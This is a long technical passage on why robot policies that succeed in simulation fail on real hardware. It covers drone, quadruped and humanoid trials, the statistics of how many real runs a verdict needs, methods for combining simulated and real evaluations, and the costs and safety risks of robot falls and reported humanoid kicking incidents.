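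A hardware failure is especially hard to explain when the robot's recorded movements match the simulation until shortly before the failure. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, trained a four-rotor drone to fly through narrow tilted gaps. The drone is 38 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, and a typical gap measured 60 by 20 centimetres. The drone must tilt to match the gap and has only 5 centimetres to spare above and below.

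Training had two stages. The first policy learned by reinforcement learning, with access to the drone's exact velocity and the position of the gap. The second policy, which flew the real drone, learned to imitate the first using only camera images, the drone's tilt and its own previous command. It didn't receive the drone's position or speed, so it had to infer them from a sequence of images using a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next.

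With a single gap, the simulator predicted the real drone's success very well. When the gap was tilted sideways by 60 degrees or less, the drone got through in 29 of 30 real flights, and simulated success was 100% at 30 degrees and 97.5% at 60. For steeper sideways tilts, it succeeded in 27 of 30 real flights, compared with 92.3% in simulation at 80 degrees. Gaps that tilted forwards were harder. In 15 real flights at each angle, the drone passed 80% of them at 45 degrees and 73.3% at 60, compared with 81.8% and 76.8% in simulation.

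Wu and colleagues then placed several gaps close together. One course had three gaps, each more than a metre behind the last. The middle one stood about 65 centimetres to the side and tilted the opposite way, so the drone had to shift sideways and roll by around 70 degrees between gaps. Under policies that completed this course in simulation, the real drone sometimes collided at the second or third gap.

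In the failed flights that the paper presents, the real drone's state after the first gap did not differ significantly from the simulated one. This suggests that the failures did not come from small errors building up, as they would if the drone left the first gap slightly too low or too fast, entered the second from an unfamiliar position, and missed.

Wu and colleagues suggest two other explanations, neither of which the paper tests. The first is that the network's memory may have differed from its memory in simulation, even though the drone's position and speed looked the same. Two drones can reach the same place at the same speed after receiving slightly different images on the way, and a recurrent policy may then give them different commands. The second is that the course leaves very little room for recovery. After the drone passes one gap, only a narrow range of movements will get it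 through the next, so a small mistake that would be harmless before a single gap causes a collision.

These were hardware-in-the-loop flights, in which a real drone flew through an empty room while a computer generated images of the gaps from its tracked position. The team used this arrangement to avoid breaking drones, but it also means that glare, blur or a badly recognized frame cannot have caused the collisions. The remaining possible causes include the drone's real aerodynamics and motors, delays, and errors in the tracking system.

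The single-gap tests would have given good reason to trust this simulator. The three-gap course used the same drone, the same kind of policy and openings of the same size, and only the sequence of gaps was new. Even so, agreement between the simulator and the real drone on single gaps did not guarantee success on the full course.

### Motors, delays and batteries

The drone trials also show how much a policy can depend on details of the motors. During training, Wu and colleagues multiplied the simulated drone's response to each command by a random factor that changed every 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They also gave the drone random pushes, each lasting a third of a second. They then trained policies without either the random factor or the pushes and compared them on the real drone, again with virtual gaps.

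Removing either made little difference to policies that received the drone's exact state, but the camera-based policies succeeded significantly less often when the gaps were tilted by 60 or 80 degrees. Some drones drifted sideways into the long edge of the frame, and others lost too much height while rolling and hit the short edge. A policy that receives the drone's speed can correct for a weak or late response immediately, but one that has to estimate speed from images detects the problem later, possibly after the drone has reached the gap.

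Delay matters for similar reasons. The drone takes about 20 milliseconds to respond to a command to rotate, and the policy may ask for up to 6 radians a second. At that rate, the drone turns by

6 × 0.02 = 0.12 radians,

or about 7 degrees, before a new command takes effect. A propeller tip 19 centimetres from the centre moves by about 2.3 centimetres in that time, which is almost half the clearance. If a simulator left out the delay altogether, a policy could learn to roll at a moment that is too late for the real drone. Wu and colleagues avoided this by measuring the delay and including it in training. Varying it at random as well brought no significant benefit, probably because an error of 30% in such a short delay would shift the propeller tip by well under a centimetre.

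Batteries are another source of error. In simulation, the policy asks for a certain thrust and gets it. The real flight controller accepts a throttle setting instead, and the same setting produces less thrust as the battery runs down. The team modelled the relationship as

T = λ₁ · V^λ₂ · (λ₃u² + (1 − λ₃)u),

where T is the thrust, V the battery voltage and u the throttle setting between 0 and 1. To find the three constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, they hung different weights from the drone and let it hover from a full battery to an empty one. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight, so each moment gave them a known thrust together with a voltage and a throttle setting. If λ₂ were 2, for instance, a 10% drop in voltage at the same throttle would cost 19% of the thrust. A policy that ignored this could clear every gap with a fresh battery and begin to hit the frames a few minutes later.

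Aljalbout and colleagues note that temperature changes how motors and sensors behave, and that simulators usually leave this out. They also point to the electronics between the policy and the motor, where motor drivers cap current and voltage to prevent damage and manufacturers often add hidden filters to the commands. A ten-second trial may end before a motor gets hot, so it would reveal a current limit but miss an overheating problem.

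### Glass walls and harder targets

Some failures come from the robot's sensors. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) ran a search program on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The program looks for a named object, such as a fridge, by recognizing things around it and heading for the kind of room where the object is likely to be. In the Habitat simulator, it found its target in 53.9% of 2,000 episodes across 20 scanned environments. On one floor of a university building, Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%.

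The operator stopped two of these trials because Spot was trying to walk through glass. The robot built its map from a depth camera, which had failed to detect the glass walls. Simulators usually calculate depth from the exact geometry of a scene, so simulated glass can be as visible as brick. In five other trials, the robot entered an area the researchers had declared off limits. If these seven trials were excluded, its success rate would have been 50.8%.

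In early tests on the robot, the recognition software missed large objects, including wheeled rubbish bins, because Spot shook the camera as it walked, causing motion blur. Chua and colleagues lowered the confidence the software needed to accept an object. That let the robot recognize more things, but it may also have contributed to the 15 trials in which the robot stopped at the wrong object.

The drop from 53.9% in simulation to 45.5% on the robot is weak evidence of a reality gap, because the real task was different. The simulated benchmark had six kinds of target, all large or medium-sized. The real trials had eleven, including laptops, paper towels and whiteboard markers. On large and medium targets alone, Spot succeeded in 25 of 48 real trials (52.1%), very close to the simulated rate. The objects and the building still differed from those in simulation, so this agreement could be a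 coincidence.

The program combines existing vision models with a rule for choosing where to go. It had not learned its search by reinforcement learning in Habitat, so none of this was a simulator exploit. But the results show why a success rate alone is a poor summary of a hardware trial. The overall rate was compatible with almost no reality gap, yet two of the 66 trials revealed that the robot would walk into glass.

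### From symptom to simulator error

Aljalbout and colleagues match many common simulator simplifications with the problems they tend to cause on hardware. The table below combines their general patterns with cases from this and earlier sections. Different faults can produce the same symptom, so the table lists possible causes to check first.

| What happens on the robot | Simplification that may be responsible | Example |
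|---|---|---|
| It gets stuck against an obstacle that it slid past in simulation | Bodies slide along whatever they touch | LoCoBot, in Kadian and colleagues |
| Its feet jitter rapidly but it barely moves forward | Faulty contact between foot and floor turns vibration into movement | The Open Ant |
| An object slips, tips over or moves less than expected | Simplified contact forces, or the wrong mass or friction | The pot in *Prism-GRPO* and the plastic bin in *SO-101 Bench* |
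| The motors cut out soon after the start | Motors can deliver any torque without reaching a current limit | Possibly the Go1, in Ma and colleagues |
| It drifts or reacts too late in fast manoeuvres | Motors respond instantly and exactly as commanded | The drone without randomized responses, in Wu and colleagues |
| Powerful movements fall short, especially late in a session | Battery voltage stays constant | General pattern, in Aljalbout and colleagues |
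| Performance drifts or new vibrations appear over time | Parts never heat up or wear out | General pattern, in Aljalbout and colleagues |
| Slow, fine movements stutter or don't start | Motor commands have unlimited precision | General pattern, in Aljalbout and colleagues |
| It freezes or slows down abruptly | Messages always arrive on time, so no fallback takes over | General pattern, in Aljalbout and colleagues |
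| It walks towards glass or misses objects while moving | Depth readings are perfect and images are sharp | Spot, in Chua and colleagues |

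## How many trials a verdict needs

Only two of Spot's 66 trials showed that the robot would walk into glass. If the researchers had stopped after 20 trials, they would have had a 48% chance of missing both, assuming the two were equally likely to come at any point in the series. A fault that appears in 3% of trials is easy to miss in a laboratory, but it would soon appear in a robot that makes dozens of trips a day.

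### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n, unless n is very small. After 20 clean runs the bound is 13.9%, because a policy with that failure rate would still complete 20 runs without a failure one time in twenty. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but 20 runs can't show that.

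| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The LoCoBot trials in the Habitat study took six minutes a run. At that pace, 299 runs would take about 30 hours. One failure in 20 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 21.6%, and a team that has seen one failure needs 473 runs in total to lower the bound to 1%.

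When a policy fails occasionally, engineers usually want a range around its observed success rate. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates this range with the Clopper-Pearson method, which includes every success rate that would not make the observed number of successes surprisingly high or low. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 runs, the 95% interval is 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs at the same success rate, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

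It takes far fewer runs to refute a simulator's prediction than to confirm it. Suppose the simulator predicts 95% success and the robot fails its first three runs. If the prediction were right, there would be a 1 in 8,000 chance of this happening. Even four failures in 20 runs would be hard to reconcile with the prediction, since the probability of four or more would be only 1.6%. Eureka's policy for the Go1 covered no distance, so a team would have needed very few runs to reject it. Exploits that matter only occasionally take more runs to find. If a policy depends on a simulator error in one run out of twenty, 20 trials will miss it 36% of the time.

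### Comparing two policies

Comparing two policies takes more runs than many people expect. Suppose policy A succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and policy B in 14 of 20. If both policies were equally good, chance alone would divide the eight failures at least as unevenly as two and six about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.24), so this gap of 20 percentage points isn't strong evidence that the policies differ. If the true success rates are 90% and 70%, a team needs about 70 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with this test.

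Starting both policies from the same 20 positions can help, because a difficult start then counts against both. Only the starts where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. In the most favourable case, A succeeds wherever B does and also from four positions where B fails. If the two policies were equally good, all four would still favour the same policy one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence.

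Adding runs until the difference becomes significant produces too many false winners, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If two policies are equally good and a team applies a test with a 5% error rate at five evenly spaced points in the series of trials, it will declare a winner about 14% of the time.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned looks. With three looks, after 10, 20 and 30 runs of each policy, the team would stop only if the p-value fell below 1.67%. Ten successes against four would stop the trial at the first look (p = 1.1%), but ten against five would not (p = 3.3%). The second result would have been significant if the team had planned a single test after ten runs of each policy, so keeping the option to continue means requiring stronger evidence at the first look.

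STEP, a procedure that Snyder and colleagues published in 2025, lets a team check results after every run with less strict stopping thresholds than it would need if each check were treated as a separate test. The team first sets the maximum number of runs it can do and the risk of a false verdict it will accept. STEP then calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each number of runs, and spreads the accepted risk over the series so that the total stays within the limit. The thresholds can be less strict because STEP takes into account that results after eleven runs largely repeat those after ten.

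A procedure of this kind can tell a very good policy from a very bad one after a few runs, but it may use the entire budget when two policies perform similarly. If the budget runs out without a verdict, the team has learned only that any difference is too small for that many runs to detect reliably, not that the policies are equal.

### One robot, one floor, one day

The calculations so far assume that each run is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet in service. Twenty runs with the same robot on the same floor in one afternoon don't meet that assumption, because the battery, the lighting and the wear in the joints may be nearly identical in all of them.

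Suppose a policy works on nine robots in ten but always fails on the tenth, whose joints have more play. A team that tests on one robot has a 90% chance of picking a good one, and will then see no failures, whether it does 20 runs or 2,000. It has a sample of only one for estimating the share of robots on which the policy fails, and the formula with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95%. To lower that bound to 13.9%, the team would need to test 20 randomly chosen robots and see no failures.

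Usually the dependence is weaker than this. If a team makes m runs on each day, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same day, its n runs are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones for estimating the average success rate. With ρ = 0.2, 100 runs on a single day are worth only about 5, and 10 runs on each of ten days are worth about 36. The same formula applies to robots, floors and operators. Few teams test on enough days to measure ρ well, but the calculation shows why spreading trials out can do more than adding to them.

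*RoboArena* (2025) lists lighting, scene layout and manufacturing differences between robots among the obstacles to fair comparison. Someone comparing two policies has good reason to hold these constant, since otherwise the better policy might lose because it ran on the worse robot, but estimating a failure rate in service requires them to vary. A single set of trials can serve both purposes if each policy runs on every robot and in every room.

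### When simulated runs can replace real ones

Simulated runs cost so little that it would be wasteful to ignore them, even if the simulator is imperfect. SureSim, a method from 2025, combines many simulated runs with a few real ones to estimate a policy's real performance:

1. The team draws n starting conditions at random from those it cares about, including the positions of objects. It runs the policy on the robot from each one.
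2. It recreates the same n conditions in the simulator and runs the policy there too. Each condition now has a real score Rᵢ and a simulated score Sᵢ.
3. It draws N further conditions in the same way, with N much larger than n, and runs the policy from these in simulation only.
4. It averages the N simulated scores and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs.
5. It calculates an interval around this corrected estimate that allows for chance in both parts.

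In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average of the N simulated scores) + (1/n) · Σ(Rᵢ − Sᵢ).

The second term removes the simulator's average error, whatever its size. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. From the 40 paired starts, it succeeds 34 times in simulation (85%) and 30 times on the robot (75%). The simulator overestimates success by 10 points on these starts, so the corrected estimate is 90% minus 10 points, or 80%. This is higher than the 75% from the real runs alone because the policy's simulated success rate was lower on the 40 starts than overall (85% versus 90%), which suggests that they happened to be harder than average.

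The width of the interval depends on the variance

Var(S)/N + Var(R − S)/n.

With 1,000 simulated runs, the first term is tiny. The second term is small if the simulated policy tends to fail from the same starts as the real one. In the example, if all 30 real successes came from starts where the simulated run also succeeded, the 95% interval would extend about 9.5 points on either side of the estimate (using a normal approximation, which is rough for so few runs). With the 40 real runs alone, it would extend 13.4 points, and the team would need about 80 real runs to match the combined result.

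If success in simulation were unrelated to success on the robot, the same formula would give an interval of ±17.5 points, wider than if the team ignored the simulator. A team can avoid this loss of precision by giving the simulated scores less weight when they track the real ones poorly. With the best weight and an unlimited number of simulated runs, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the real runs alone, where ρ is now the correlation between Rᵢ and Sᵢ. For the same precision, a team then needs 19% as many real runs at ρ = 0.9 and 91% as many at ρ = 0.3. Consistent with this calculation, the SureSim experiments showed no gain when the correlation was weak.

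This correlation is between individual runs of one policy, whereas the SRCC compares the average scores of different policies. A simulator might rank ten policies perfectly without predicting which starting conditions will make any of them fail.

The method will not, on average, inflate the estimate for a policy that exploits a simulator error, because the correction comes from that policy's own hardware trials. But it may not save many hardware trials, because training in simulation often continues until the policy succeeds in almost every simulated run. If all the simulated runs succeed, the simulated scores are constant and can't help predict which real runs will fail, so the team has to rely on its n real runs alone. Those runs also have to sample the conditions of deployment, because no number of simulated runs can correct for hardware trials that all took place on one unusually level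 floor.

### Does the simulator pick the right policy?

Often a team only wants to know which of several policies to take to the robot. The SRCC is one measure of whether a simulator can tell it. Another, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), came with SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 2024. It weighs each ranking mistake by how much it would cost on the robot. For K policies with simulated scores sᵢ and real scores rᵢ,

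MMRV = (1/K) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (|rᵢ − rⱼ| · Vᵢⱼ),

where Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. For each policy, the formula takes the costliest wrong comparison involving it, and then averages over policies.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of real runs. A simulator that swaps the best two has an MMRV of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.033. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 0.35 + 0.35)/3 = 0.233. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the policies. With the first mistake, a team that picked the policy ranked first in simulation would get a real success rate 5 percentage points below the best available. The second mistake wouldn't affect the team's first choice, but it has the higher MMRV because MMRV measures how badly a simulator can mislead someone comparing any two policies,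 not only someone looking for the best.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) used these measures to compare three simulated benchmarks. It tested five vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policies performed nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: scene appearance, scene layout, instruction wording, and the object to handle (which the paper calls behaviour). Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 simulated runs and 5 real ones. The whole study included 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs.

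| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The figures are averages over the kinds of change that each benchmark supports, and SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects. Results differ greatly between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed.

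The thousand real runs are spread thinly. Each policy gets 45 runs for each kind of change, five on each of nine tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 15 points either side, so some of the real rankings may be wrong. With only five policies, a simulator's ranking could also match the real one by chance. REALM's Spearman correlation for unfamiliar objects was 0.7, and 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five policies would agree with the real one at least that well. The paper warns against reading its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

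Other simulators learn to predict camera images instead of calculating forces. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on about 600 recorded episodes per task, which one person could collect in around six hours. The policy sends a movement command, the model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image as if it came from a real camera. The team tested four kinds of policy on four tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block and threading a rope through clips, with 20 starts per task. They tested both finished policies and versions saved partway through training.

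Simulated and real scores were strongly and positively correlated on all four tasks, though on three of them the model scored the policies slightly too high. The test was fairly easy, because the starting situations came from the same range as the model's training recordings, and half-trained policies are usually easy to tell from finished ones. Choosing between two finished policies of similar quality is harder, and Wang and colleagues claim only that a policy that does substantially better in the model is likely to do better on the robot.

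*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real scores, using simulated rooms generated from panoramic photographs. Lu and colleagues tested four policies on three tasks, with both scenes and objects either familiar or unfamiliar. Each configuration had 100 simulated runs and 20 real ones. The number of policies is again small, although testing each at four levels of difficulty gives 16 points on the graph. Some of the correlation probably comes from the levels themselves. If unfamiliar objects lower every policy's score in both simulation and reality, the scores will correlate even if the simulated ones don't show which policy is best at a given level. Lu and colleagues also report that the policy rankings carried over from simulation to reality. They cite PolaRiS, a 2025 system that also builds simulated tests from real scenes,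 among earlier work that found strong correlations.

### Policies that trained against the simulator

The policies in these three studies from 2026 learned by imitating demonstrations, not by making millions of attempts in the test simulator to find what it rewards. SIMPLER was also designed for policies that learned from real recordings. A high correlation for such policies may not hold for one that reinforcement learning has optimized in the same simulator.

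A simple model shows why. Write a policy's simulated score as s = r + b, where r is its real score and b the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose that, across a group of imitation-trained policies, r has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, b has one of 8, and the two are independent. The correlation between simulated and real scores is then

20 / √(20² + 8²) = 0.93.

Suppose a team optimizes several policies in this simulator and all of them become fairly good, so that the standard deviation of r is only 5 points. Even if the simulator's errors are no larger than before, the correlation falls to 5/√(5² + 8²) = 0.53. Training also favours policies with a large b. If some policies find an exploit and others don't, b will vary more. If its standard deviation rose to 15 points, the correlation would fall to 0.32.

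The Habitat study partly tests this inference, because all nine of its policies were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Their simulated scores predicted their performance on the robot poorly until the researchers switched off sliding. But the study had no comparison group of policies never trained in a simulator, so it doesn't show how much of the poor correlation came from training in one.

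In the Open Ant trials, the fastest of ten policies in simulation came sixth on the robot. This result supports the same conclusion but has the same limitation. A direct test, which the 2026 studies didn't run, would take a group of imitation-trained policies, measure the correlation between their simulated and real performance, then optimize each one in the simulator and measure the correlation again.

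One of them, *A Practical Recipe*, comes close. It also gave the five models extra training on demonstrations recorded in REALM. A small amount improved agreement with the robot, raising the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse than before any extra training at showing which kinds of change hurt them most. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to the simulated tasks. They were imitating demonstrations, so this isn't evidence about exploits, but it shows that training in a simulator can make that simulator a less informative test.

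NVIDIA claims that a strong score in the simulator where a model was fine-tuned shows only that the model memorized the setup. The improvement after light training in REALM suggests that this is too sweeping, because some familiarity with a simulator's cameras and colours can remove failures that would never occur on the robot. The concern is much more convincing for a policy that has had every opportunity to discover the simulator's mistakes. For such a policy, a correlation measured on imitation-trained models is a reason to try the simulator, but the team should measure the correlation again on several of its own optimized policies before skipping hardware trials.

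### Sharing robots

Few laboratories can carry out hundreds of runs on many robots, so several groups have begun to share robots. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) call testing on real machines indispensable and describe a large-scale evaluation of this kind. AutoEval, also from 2025, reduces the labour by automatically scoring each run and returning objects to their starting positions.

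A much smaller service, armnet, lets anyone submit a policy for 20 runs on a real two-armed robot. The robot must press a green button with its left arm and then a yellow one with its right. Sensors in the button box score each run, and the buttons spring back, so no one has to judge the runs or reset the scene. This keeps the cost of each run low and the scoring consistent. But even if all 20 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%, and the result applies only to that robot and that box.

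*RoboArena* instead lets evaluators in a distributed network choose their own tasks and surroundings. They compare two policies without knowing which is which. Both policies in a pair run under similar conditions, but conditions vary widely between pairs. This variation addresses much of the problem of testing on one robot and one floor. However, the result is a ranking, and even the top policy may fail too often to deploy.

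RoboDojo combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones on three models of robot arm, and its public leaderboard includes 30 policies. If enough of these policies run on the robots, they could support much better estimates of the correlation between simulated and real scores than the four or five policies in most of the studies above.

The largest plan is RoboColosseum, a project in partnership with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, reports that the company announced more than 100 robots, including Unitree G1 humanoids and several kinds of arm, in 140 environments. The partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of evaluation and publish every run, including failures. At six minutes a run, that would be 100,000 runs, enough to test more than 330 policies 299 times each.

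Publishing every run would also address selective reporting, which no formula for confidence bounds can fix. O'Shei complains that some laboratories write up only the successful grasps. If a team makes 60 runs and reports only its best 20, the 13.9% bound is meaningless, and readers cannot tell.

These facilities suit general-purpose arm policies better than they suit many simulation-trained controllers. A walking policy for a laboratory's own robot depends on that machine's motors and joints, so the laboratory usually has to run the trials itself. A failed run may break the only robot it has.

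## What a failed trial costs and whom it endangers

Even a successful run occupies a robot and a person who can stop it, and someone usually has to put everything back in place before the next run. The Habitat study's 405 real runs took 40.5 hours. A failed run can also require a repair, and nobody can test anything else on that robot until a technician finishes it.

Robot prices vary widely. Boston Dynamics put Spot on sale for $74,500 in 2020, and Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, announced its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, the technology journalist Koetsier (2026) points readers to a slow, basic humanoid that costs $3,555. The purchase price roughly caps the cost of a repair, but even a cheap robot can hold up a project for six weeks if replacing it takes that long.

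The table below gives the cost of a 20-run session and of one damaging fall. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | A $50,000 robot lasts for 1,000 hours of testing | $50 an hour |
| Supervision | One engineer watches and resets the scene | $60 an hour |
| One session | 20 runs of 6 minutes, each with a 4-minute reset | $367 |
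| Repair | Parts and labour | $3,000 |
| Lost weeks | Two engineers lose half their working time for two weeks | $4,800 |

On these figures, a damaging fall costs $7,800, as much as 21 uneventful sessions, mostly because of the wait. A laboratory with a spare robot would avoid much of the delay. The repair can also spoil earlier results. If the robot breaks halfway through a comparison of two policies and comes back with a new gearbox, the later runs may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

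### Why simulator exploits are hard on a robot

A policy that has learned to exploit idealised motors or contacts can do more damage than one that has learned too little. The undertrained policy may just stand still or topple over, while the exploiting policy commands movements that no real joint could perform. In most simulators parts never wear out, crack or overheat, so training doesn't discourage violent movement unless the reward penalises it.

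Rapid reversals are a good example. Suppose a joint swings by A radians to either side of its middle position, f times a second. The torque needed to move the limb back and forth peaks at

τ = I · A · (2πf)²,

where I is the limb's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned. Take a light limb with I = 0.1 kg·m² and a swing of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. At two swings a second, the motor needs 1.6 newton-metres. At ten it needs 39, and at 25, the fastest swing that a policy issuing 50 commands a second can request, it needs 247. A small humanoid motor might reach 50.

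A simulator with no torque limit would deliver all 247. The real motor saturates, pushing as hard as it can in one direction and then the other without reaching the commanded positions. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat in the windings grows with the square of current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. At every reversal, the gear teeth also cross the small gap between them and knock together.

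In a hard landing, the average force that stops a moving part is its mass times its speed, divided by the stopping time. If a 5-kilogram leg hits the floor at 2 metres a second and a soft simulated contact stops it over 20 milliseconds, the force is 500 newtons. If a real floor stops it in 5 milliseconds, the force is 2,000 newtons. Even if a simulator calculates the larger force correctly, it may not penalize the policy for it.

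The jerky Go1 policies that Ma and colleagues tested show how violent such movement can look on hardware, although nobody established that these policies exploited the simulator. Some exploits are mild. For example, if a wheeled robot's policy relies on sliding along walls and the robot gets stuck against a cardboard box, it will probably need only a push.

Engineers can look for some of the warning signs before a trial. From a log of the simulated commands, they can find how often each joint reverses and how much torque it requires, then compare those numbers with the motor's data sheet. This comparison does not require an accurate simulation of the resulting movement.

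### Why cutting power makes a balancing robot fall

When a factory arm runs into trouble, the usual response is to cut the power. Brakes clamp its joints, and the arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. A draft safety standard from ISO, the international standards body, describes such machines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

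The fall is quick. Treat the robot as a stiff pole with all its mass at height h, leaning by a small angle θ₀ and not yet moving when the power goes. Its lean after t seconds is approximately

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t · √(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, soon grows almost exponentially. With the mass at 0.7 metres, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 20 degrees in about 0.8 seconds. Real robots are likely to go down sooner, because their knees and hips fold without power and because a walking robot is already moving.

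Whether to use the emergency stop is a difficult choice for a humanoid's operator. If the robot starts kicking, leaving the power on lets it kick again, but cutting the power may drop it on whoever is next to it.

The main alternative is a controlled stop, in which the motors bring the robot into a stable posture before losing power. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall if its motors then switch off. But the robot needs a working battery, working sensors and a controller that can make it kneel. If that controller is the policy under test, it may fail when the operator needs to stop the robot.

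### What falls did to one humanoid

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, repeatedly made a PM01 humanoid fall, with and without padding, by making it slip, trip over obstacles and lose power. The robot is 1.38 metres tall and weighs 42 kilograms. Without padding, it suffered severe hardware failures after only one or two dynamic falls, such as sideways slips. The falls cracked housings, jammed or broke actuators and damaged circuit boards, so the team had to repair the robot before it could continue.

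The padding stays soft under slow pressure but stiffens in less than a millisecond under an impact. In a standard test that drops a 5-kilogram weight from one metre, 12 millimetres of padding reduced the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. If a PM01 falls and its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 250 joules, five times as much as the falling weight.

The team simulated 1,300 falls to decide where the pads should go, and compared the points of impact with the damage on scrapped robots. Both indicated that the pads should cover the sides of the body and the protruding joints. With the pads on, the robot fell and got up again more than thirty times in a row with no visible damage or loss of function. The area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure shrank from 675 to 143 square centimetres.

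The contrast is large enough to be convincing for this robot, though four of the paper's fifteen authors work for its maker, EngineAI. How long the protection lasts is less certain. Thirty falls without damage give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the chance of damage in one fall, assuming that falls don't weaken the robot. They probably do, at least without pads. A bare elbow joint dropped repeatedly from one metre failed after about twenty drops, so a robot that seems unharmed after a fall may be closer to breaking. The pads also leave the cameras and laser scanners exposed, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how the material ages.

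Padding protects both the robot and what it hits. When the PM01's arm hit a punching bag at a fixed speed, the pads reduced the peak pressure on the bag from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals.

### Injuries and near misses during tests

Press reports describe several cases in which a humanoid hit someone or came close, but few establish why. In one of the better-explained cases, from December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked the engineer controlling it. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, he was wearing a motion-capture suit, and the robot was copying his movements. He tried a martial-arts kick while the two faced the same way, and the robot's copy struck him in the groin. On this account, the robot worked as intended, and the mistake was standing within its reach.

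Yet OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the kick to a malfunction. The entry lists the engineer's pain as a realized harm in one note, but according to another, nobody reported an injury. A count of malfunctions based on such records would include this case, which may not have been a malfunction.

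Accounts of a second kick, in September 2026, contradict each other. In Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*, the robot knocks a remote control out of an engineer's hands at a public demonstration, and the developers have announced no cause. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* places the event in a laboratory in Shaoxing and reports that kicks passed close to the engineer's face and one hit his phone. The Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. If that report is accurate, they had probably not finished their diagnosis. The reports that mention injuries agree that there were none.

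In August 2026, a humanoid training in Beijing for a robot sports competition ran into a barrier at full speed, threw sparks and fell. Aktuálně.cz reports that it had set off too fast and could not brake, but that doesn't establish the underlying cause. Landymore (2026) also describes the crash in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*. A policy trained on a simulated floor with too much grip could fail this way, but so could a policy that received a late stop command, or a sound policy on a robot with worn soles. A robot can be dangerous even when suspended. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) records a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane and brought the crane down.

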